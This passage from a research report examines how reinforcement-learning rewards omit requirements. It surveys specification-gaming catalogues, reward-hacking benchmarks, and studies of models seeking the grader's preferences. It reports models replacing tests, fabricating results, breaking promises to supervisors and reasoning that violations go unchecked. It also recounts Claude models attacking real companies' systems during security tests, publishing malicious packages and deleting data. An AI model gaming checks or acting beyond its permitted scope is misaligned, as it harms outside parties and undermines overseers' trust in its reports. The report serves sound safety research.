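The neglected requirement, that the code solve the problem, was also plainly functional. In some runs, the model first combined correct solutions with replaced tests. The replaced tests guaranteed a pass, so correct solutions added nothing to the reward, and the model later stopped giving them.

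Very little exploration was enough to start this behaviour. Training compared 16 attempts at each problem, so if 0.09% of attempts tried to exploit the flaw, only about one group in 70 would contain such an attempt. The behaviour still became dominant within 80 to 100 steps.

The environment also shows how hard it is to add the missing requirement back. With perfect detection, a penalty for exploiting the flaw kept the rate of exploitation near zero. Discarding the attempts that exploited it worked slightly less well, with a rate of 0.9%. Replacing the tests also continued to become more common, probably because attempts that did so and also solved the problem still counted towards training. When the detector was right only 90% of the time, the average rate was 15% even with penalties, because one run failed badly.

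### Rubrics that reward additions

A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric lacks a criterion that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

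Judge error was measured by taking the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and finding the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

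Many of these errors leave a stated requirement out of the reward. In the most common kind, about a third of the total, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for meeting just one, so the other no longer affected the reward. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

A better judge can't correct a rubric with something missing. On medical questions with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

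| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the criteria in the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things the answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, including false statements. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. After weighting, the rise added about 13 points out of 100 to the score and the fall subtracted less than 0.2. Avoiding every listed mistake would have added only about 4 points.

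This is partly misweighting and partly omission. A rubric author can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. It is also easier to check that something is present than that something is absent. A judge can confirm that an answer mentions a drug interaction by finding one sentence, but must check every claim to confirm that the answer contains nothing false. Requirements about what to avoid can be functional or non-functional, since factual correctness is arguably functional and conciseness isn't.

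The evidence that the rubric caused the decline is weaker than in the Qwen3-4B environment, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not train a model on a repaired rubric, which they suggest as a next step. The training method, GRPO, may also have contributed to the long answers. Kadam cites research showing that it has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. But the choice of rubric does affect the result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a comparison in which a model trained on rubrics written with the help of reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

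### Rewards for correct answers alone

Most rewards for mathematical reasoning give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward is p for guessing and 0 for admitting ignorance, so guessing has the higher expected reward however small p is. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. These rewards leave calibration out entirely, because the model's stated confidence doesn't affect them.

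In 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues added it to the reward. Their method, RLCR, asks the model for a confidence q along with its answer and pays

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, and its value there is p². For a model that is right 60% of the time, claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36. Being right more often still pays, because p² rises with p.

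*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse, while RLCR, which adds a calibration term to the reward, improved it without lowering accuracy. This comes close to the ideal comparison, since it uses the same kind of training with and without the requirement in the reward. It also shows that a requirement can be added with little loss in performance. Calibration is easy to add because the verifier already checks whether the answer is correct.

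Two other results from 2025 suggest the same thing, though the experiments were less controlled. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average on AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer. They compared finished models, which differ in more than their rewards. Fu and colleagues built MathIF, which adds instructions such as a length limit to math problems, and found that training for reasoning often made models worse at following those instructions, particularly in long responses.

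A reward can also leave out the requirement that a program do something useful. Kadam's review found that reinforcement learning on a single automated measure of code quality can produce models that write trivial code. If a reward checks only security, for example, an empty program earns full marks because it has no vulnerabilities.

Training therefore seems no more likely to preserve functional requirements than non-functional ones when the reward omits them. Models stopped producing working code when it wasn't rewarded, just as they lost calibration and brevity. If trained agents neglect security more often than functionality, the more likely reason is that designers leave security out of the reward more often.

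### When an unrewarded quality holds steady or improves

Some qualities survive training that ignores them, and a formula from evolutionary biology helps to explain which. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning. In its general form,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + transmission.

Here z measures the trait in one attempt, and w measures how strongly training reinforces that attempt compared with the average. The covariance is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to receive more reinforcement. The transmission term covers changes in the trait that come from the update itself rather than from selecting some attempts over others.

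Suppose that half of an agent's attempts include documentation. These pass the tests 40% of the time, and the others pass 50% of the time because they leave more time for the code. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their reward, the documented share falls to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

If documented attempts passed more often instead, the share would rise, although the reward never mentions documentation.

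The paper tested the equation on a model that learned school mathematics from a reward for correct answers only. It tracked patterns of activity inside the network, some initially associated with success and others with failure. To remove the transmission term, the experiment let training change only later layers of the network, so a given text always produced the same pattern. The equation accurately accounted for how the patterns changed over 20 updates. The patterns soon levelled off while accuracy continued to improve, so an unrewarded trait can stop changing while the model is still learning. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for qualities that people care about over thousands of updates.

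In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. With their first two rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and pick the better one. The realism of the auditor's test scenarios rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, although nothing rewarded realism separately.

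False alarms, by contrast, stayed rare only if the training also included models with nothing to hide. This fits the covariance explanation. A model is probably more likely to reveal hidden misbehaviour in a scenario that looks real, so realism helps the auditor win, but restraint in making accusations can't help if every model it investigates has something to hide. The judge may also have preferred realistic investigations when it compared them as a whole, in which case the reward did cover realism indirectly.

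Agents also sometimes fail to find a gap in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments that planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer when the bias had less to do with the task. An omission may therefore look harmless only because training stopped too soon.

Reinforcement learning can fail to teach an agent a requirement that it rarely meets before training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents play games in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. If an agent already switched to the hammer often enough, training taught it when to switch and closed 74% to 95% of the gap to the best possible play. If it rarely switched, training reinforced using the key and cut the already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter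 to a half.

The reward was correct in both cases. A designer who remembers to test a requirement such as handling a full disk may still get an agent that does this worse than before, if the agent hardly ever tries the right response.

### Indifference to what is unscored, or attention to the grader

An agent may neglect unscored requirements because training wore away habits that earned nothing, or because it learned to work out what the grader (the program or model that scores it) checks and to concentrate on that. These causes are hard to tell apart during training, but the agent should respond differently to new information in each case. An agent that concentrates on what the grader checks would write safer code once it believed that the grader checks security, while one that had merely lost the habit would have no particular reason to change.

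In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believe to test whether they attend to the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose wishes the model follows.

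The researchers had to set two authorities against each other because, in early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. They also checked the method on three models trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four.

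They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
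|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. It could keep promises, as the 9% shows, but by default it acted as if only finishing counted. Lost habits can't easily explain such a large increase. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

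The same trend appeared with morally neutral coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with any other authority, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise test, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

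Directly rewarding exploits seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. For one style choice, the average shift was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The shifts were much smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 2 points for the original model and 15 for the version trained to cheat.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce the main result in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Training did not make Olmo 3 follow the grader more, so reinforcement learning with automatic scoring doesn't always have this effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in size, training tasks and probably the amount of reinforcement learning, and a single replication can't show which difference matters.

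Variety in the training tasks may be one reason models learn to seek reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which, given enough variety, reward-seeking prevails even if it starts out very rare.

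Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes, split evenly among the environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets 1,000 episodes of practice if there are ten environments, and ten episodes if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 episodes in both cases. Testing the prediction would require several training runs with equal computation and different numbers of environments, followed by a measurement like the one Højmark and colleagues used.

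If the prediction is right, adding more varied tasks could backfire, though developers often do this when an agent has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set. Højmark and colleagues point out that more variety may not remove reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly predicts its graders can earn as much reward as one that does what its developers intend. When the reward omits a requirement that takes effort to meet, the reward-seeker can earn more, since it spends that effort on something the grader checks.

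## What the catalogues of specification gaming show

Researchers were collecting examples of specification gaming long before anyone measured how common it is. These collections are the most familiar evidence that rewards leave out requirements. Whether they also show which kinds of requirements rewards tend to leave out depends on how the examples were selected.

### How a case gets into a catalogue

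Victoria Krakovna started the best-known list in 2018 by merging several older ones into a spreadsheet, which initially had 30 examples. Anyone can propose another through an online form, but Krakovna accepts only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a suboptimal solution. Publicity affects submissions, and a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that announced the list, reports new ones "as a result of the recent attention".

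For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. A "fitness function" serves as the reward in this work, because the candidates that score highest on it get the most offspring. Two of the collection's four categories, badly chosen fitness functions and exploited bugs, concern failures of specification. The other two cover legitimate solutions that surprised people and resemblances to biology.

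Collections for language-model agents rely less on volunteers. For METR's *MALT* (2025), people reviewed and labelled agent transcripts, including ordinary runs for comparison. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, used a language model to search its own evaluation logs and had people check the cases of successful cheating. *RH-Detect* (2026) merges parts of eleven public datasets. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gathers recent incidents from company and research reports, including some in which agents broke into outside systems during tests.

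### Sixty-two cases, sorted by the missing requirement

The fullest available version of Krakovna's list is *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy saved by April 2024. It has 62 entries, from sources dated 1983 to 2021. It lacks later additions, such as a case in which OpenAI's o1-preview pretended to fine-tune a model.

The tally below is original to this report. Each entry counts once, under the first requirement in the table that the behaviour violated. The classification is based on the list's description of each entry, supplemented by Lehman and colleagues' account where they describe the same case.

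| Requirement | Entries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator or game must behave like the world it stands for | 22 | 35% | Simulated creatures twitch to build up calculation errors and swim impossibly fast |
| The score must be measured honestly | 12 | 19% | A program-repair system deletes the files that hold the correct answers |
| The task itself must get done | 14 | 23% | A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball vibrates against it |
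| Nothing else may be damaged | 1 | 2% | A board-game player crashes its opponents' programs |
| Resources are limited | 0 | 0% | None |
| Rare failures matter | 0 | 0% | None |
| The result must come by acceptable means | 13 | 21% | An image classifier infers labels from where the files sit on the hard drive |

The first class also includes models of the world an agent has learned, because the agent can exploit their mistakes in the same way. "Acceptable means" comes last because it applies only when the agent really achieved the result.

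Many entries could go elsewhere. These are the main borderline cases:

| Entry | Counted under | Also arguable |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm moves the table to bring a block to its target | Means | Damage |
| A boat circles instead of finishing its race, crashing as it goes | Task | Damage |
| The repair system deletes the answer files | Measurement | Damage |
| A robot vacuum cleaner drives backwards because it has no bumpers behind | Measurement | Damage |
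| Strategy-game players crash the game to avoid losing | Measurement | Simulator or damage |
| Simulated animals breed in order to eat their young, since birth costs no energy | Simulator | Resources |
| An agent in the game Q*bert repeatedly lures an enemy off a cliff | Simulator | Task |
| A key reappears in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps by design | Simulator | Means |
| A robot tricks a wall sensor because of a bug | Simulator | Measurement |
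| Networks learn the order of the mushrooms they see, not which are poisonous | Means | Task |
| A circuit meant to oscillate picks up radio signals from nearby computers | Task | Means |
| A walker grows very long legs and falls onto its goal | Means | Task |
| A text model writes obscenities after a bug reverses its reward | Measurement | Task |

The boundaries between the large classes are therefore imprecise, but the low counts for damage, resources and rare failures are more robust. Even if every arguable case were counted as damage or resources, these three classes would together have 7 of the 62 entries, or 11%.

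### A boat, an aircraft and a board game

The most famous entry comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners but never finished the race. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced and included the game in an internal benchmark.

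The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

OpenAI took this score from the game, whose makers had written it for human players. People who start a boat race usually want to finish it, even if finishing earns no points. Lehman and colleagues offer a similar explanation for gaming in automated program repair, where people write the tests with human programmers in mind. In one project, the tests checked that a sorting program's output was in order. The repair system made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

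The second case depends on a faulty simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Lower forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot gave a better score. Feldt expected a difficult search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

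The solutions applied forces so large that the computer's memory could not hold the number, which rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its last digit. The simulator then recorded a violent stop as one with no force. The formula included the pilot's safety, so someone who read only the formula would have found nothing missing.

The one entry under damage comes from a class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin, also in 1997. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program was a neural network that could choose squares extremely far away because of how it encoded moves. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The score rewarded wins and included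 no penalty for crashing an opponent's program.

### What the catalogue is likely to miss

The tally appears to contradict what reviewers find in code. They object to missing documentation and poor structure in patches that pass every test, and attacks succeed against many working programs. None of the 62 entries concerns documentation, structure or security. The closest is a circuit that did its job with the help of a disconnected component. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only on one particular chip and at the laboratory's temperature, so it wasn't portable.

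Krakovna's definition explains much of the difference. An agent that writes working code without documentation has cut a corner, but the code isn't a clear hack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses a broader definition that includes "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions", so a catalogue built on that definition could look very different.

Someone also has to notice the behaviour before it can be catalogued. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good. Peter Krcah investigated when simulated creatures bred for jumping suddenly improved almost tenfold, and found that they were tall poles turning somersaults. Neglecting documentation usually causes no such jump in scores. Even clear hacks can be hard to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collects 169 runs of AI research agents that contain hacks, 128 of them inserted artificially. The median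 run has 264 commands, of which one is part of a hack.

To enter a catalogue, a failure also has to be interesting enough for people to repeat. Rogero includes a case in which several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins unusually often. OpenAI had used a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models. A reward that made answers slightly harder to follow might do more harm, but few people would talk about it.

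These filters can make the rarer of two problems look more common. Suppose neglected documentation is ten times as common as clear gaming, but each case is only a hundredth as likely to enter a catalogue. The catalogue will then contain ten cases of gaming for every case of neglected documentation.

The setting also matters, because only two of the 62 entries involve repairing software. Most of the others take place in games, simulations or laboratory experiments, where nobody needs to document the winning creature or player or maintain it for years.

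The setting also explains the single entry under damage better than the filters do. The filters should favour destructive side effects, which are easy to notice and make good stories, but a simulated creature on an empty plain has little to destroy. In AppWorld and WorkArena, which have payments and office records to disturb, Abrich found verifiers that accepted unrequested changes.

Resource limits seem to be missing from Krakovna's list partly by chance, since Lehman and colleagues describe two relevant examples that it doesn't include. In one, an evolved lens system outperformed known designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In the other, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and the repair system produced programs that slept forever. The absence of rare failures is easier to explain,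 because someone who watches a few runs is unlikely to see one.

The catalogue also includes obvious faults that designers later fixed, as Knox and colleagues suspect happened with driving rewards. Krcah first scored jumping by the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height of the block that had started lowest, which led to the somersaulting poles. Several of Lehman and colleagues' gaming stories end with a corrected score or simulator, so they are a poor guide to the gaps in finished rewards.

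The 14 entries in which the task didn't get done still prove that a reward can omit its designers' main functional requirement. But they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, or whether non-functional requirements are omitted more often. The 22 simulator entries may also be relevant outside simulations. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment. Their example is a system for managing real traffic whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes.

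### Suites that sample tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these filters by giving many models the same tasks and counting every case of gaming, including the dull ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses this approach in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service agent can choose not to send angry customers the link for rating its work.

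Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Average rates were highest for three weaknesses: easy programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, multiple-choice questions where the model learns that the grader favours a wrong answer, and the sales quota.

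The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the difference may be because much of the training consisted of coding tasks. Forbidding the relevant exploit reduced gaming to almost nothing in the sales setting but helped less with the programming problems, and in ordinary use a developer would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

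*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports reward hacking rates for 13 models on longer tasks with files and tools. Harder versions of the tasks require more honest work but offer the same shortcuts. The table shows nine of the models, all now old.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
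| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Differences between the lowest rates mean little, because they rest on very few cases. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but only R1-Zero's later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

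The types of exploit differ from those on Krakovna's list. The most common, at 31% of all exploits, was skipping required steps or inventing their results. In one run, an agent that had to train and evaluate a model found that the checker required only a model file and three numbers, so it submitted an empty file and made up the numbers. In another 24%, agents took answers from files that weren't meant to be part of the task. Faults in simulated physics, the largest class on Krakovna's list, can't arise in this kind of work, but agents with access to a file system have many more ways to bypass a procedure.

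EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed of about 750 programming problems whose verifiers have 26 kinds of weakness. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

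Success also varied by type of weakness. Both models showed some ability to replace the functionality under test with an imitation, but only after training on other exploits. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, seemed to do well at exploiting inadequate tests because its honest solutions often failed in unusual cases that the tests didn't cover. Such mistakes also inflated the apparent rate of hacking during reinforcement learning. A weak verifier rewards an honest mistake and a deliberate exploit equally, so a designer can't tell from the reward alone which one training is reinforcing.

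Gaming rates from different suites aren't comparable. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges found gaming in 57.1% of runs across seven agents. This is far above Thaman's rates, but the opportunities to game differ. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring general trends from such comparisons. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models game more often.

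The suites don't rely on volunteers to notice cases and find them worth reporting, but they mostly keep the narrow definition. Each of the eight settings in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offers a specific exploit, and none of Thaman's six categories covers work that is correct but badly documented or insecure. Researchers could cover such neglect by giving agents a written requirement, such as a documentation rule, and comparing how often they meet it when the tests check for it and when they don't.

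## Where trained agents are expected to cut corners, and where they do

Such a comparison requires writing down predictions before seeing the results. If rewards tend to leave out certain kinds of requirements, and training teaches agents to spend little effort on those, then agents should neglect some requirements of the file-upload feature much more than others.

### Seven predictions

| Agents should neglect a requirement... | In the upload example | What would count against the prediction |
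|---|---|---|
| more if checking it is expensive | Uploads stay fast with 200 users | Agents meet it as often as an equally difficult requirement with a quick test |
| more if the harm comes after the episode | The documentation explains the feature | Later changes take no more work in agents' code than in human code with the same test results |
| more if failures are rare | No file disappears when the disk is full | Agents handle a full disk as reliably as common errors that need similar code |
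| more if it spans many tasks | Every upload calls the shared permission check | Agents follow project-wide rules as often as rules for a single task |
| more if nobody stated it | A second file with the same name does not replace the first | Stating it makes no difference |
| less if a cheap test covers it | The application refuses files over 10 MB | Agents violate it as often as untested requirements |
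| less if it comes free with success | Unrelated code stays as it was | Agents violate it more often as their pass rate rises |

If an agent neglects a requirement that its reward left out, that alone does not show that the reward caused the neglect. An agent may lose files when the disk is full because the code to prevent it is hard to write, regardless of what the reward covered. A fair test compares rewarded and unrewarded requirements of equal difficulty, in the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

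Several of the conditions often occur together. The malicious file name example helps separate them, because the requirement is easy to test but is unstated and rarely comes up in ordinary use.

### What agents leave behind in real projects

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time. This removes the effects of stable differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them.

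In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code scanner rose by 30.3% on average and code complexity rose by 41.6%, and both increases lasted.

Most of this increase came from having more code. After adjusting for project size, He and colleagues found no effect on warnings, and the effect on complexity shrank to 9%. Only that 9% suggests that the code itself was harder to understand. Greater complexity and more warnings also slowed work the following month. A verifier that scores each task when it ends can't detect this later slowdown, so the result fits the prediction about delayed harm.

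The study is limited as evidence about agents because a configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, not how much anyone used it, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. But the effects on quality were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the changes, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the effects. He et al. suggest that training may put passing tests ahead of readability, but their data can't test this.

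In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that five AI assistants had written or helped to write in 6,299 projects, and ran scanners on the code before and after each commit. The percentages below are their counts divided by the total number of commits.

| Type of issue | Commits that added at least one | Issues added per issue fixed | Most common example |
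|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (signs of poor maintainability) | 8.5% | 0.98 | One handler catches every kind of error |
| Security | 1.7% | About 1.5 | The code builds a file path in a way that may let users reach other folders |
| Correctness | 0.5% | More than 1 | The code uses a name that nothing defines |

Two of these examples closely match untested requirements in the upload feature. The unsafe file path is the "../settings" problem. The other, catching every error in one handler, often means ignoring failures the programmer did not foresee. In one project, Claude wrote code that loads stored data and silently carries on if loading fails for any reason. Such code works until loading fails, which is consistent with the prediction about rare failures.

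The order of the first column also fits the predictions, since correctness errors appeared in the fewest commits. But the scanners have different numbers of rules for each type, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

The second column fits less well with the idea that agents neglect whatever takes a lot of effort to check. The same kind of automatic scanner finds all three types of issue, yet the assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added and made security worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that code smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while security requires understanding how the program behaves. If so, the difference would come from the assistants' ability. Alternatively, the projects may have had few security faults left to fix.

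The study has no human comparison group, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. It also leaves out documentation, tests and architecture, which are among the things that take the most effort to check. About 22.7% of the issues it tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

### Models that left the exercise

Some requirements, such as limits on where an agent may act, apply to every task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed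 to attack.

| Model | What it did | What it discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Signs that the internet was real |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system near its target's network address | The same signs, until it recognised a real company's name |
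| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted an account | The question of whether it had permission |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read someone's personal information | The possibility that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise |

Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It regarded them at the time as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. Its later experiments cast doubt on that reading. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its session one at a time, the model judged 79% to come from real systems, though during the session it had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

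Anthropic also replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It abandoned its route for uploading the package only after an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet.

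Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice prohibiting access, and to zero when the model received a direct instruction.

A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Stating the limit therefore helped, as the prediction about unstated requirements implies, but the effect wore off quickly. The original sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a rule in the opening prompt might have had little influence by the end.

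This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration error. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

### Did the reward leave out the limits?

The incidents meet several of the conditions for neglect. Nobody had stated the limits, they apply to many tasks, and the harm fell on people outside the exercise. But at least two of the models also had no acceptable way to finish. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times.

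When Anthropic replayed the research model's session with a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. Some of the misconduct therefore depended on the lack of such a command in the original test, although a person in that position would still be expected to stop.

Anthropic's training records contain direct signs that its models distinguish what a score covers from what it doesn't. A classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint but argued its way around it. It flagged about 2% to 4% of episodes, depending on the model and stage of training. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, or very roughly one training episode in 100, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In one case, it decided that force-quitting a program broke the rules but that the grading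 covered only the final state of the file. In other flagged episodes, it guessed what the answer key contained (15.5% of those flagged) or dismissed a failing test as unrelated (10.5%).

During training, the rate of this habit fell from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5 and stayed roughly flat for three of the other four models. It should have risen if the reward had been strengthening the habit. Anthropic found no single root cause. These are mild cases, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to the conduct in the incidents.

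Changing the reward is a better test. Anthropic built training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, so the only way to earn reward was to accept failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. A model judge then rated how severely each version distorted evidence to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10.

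| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
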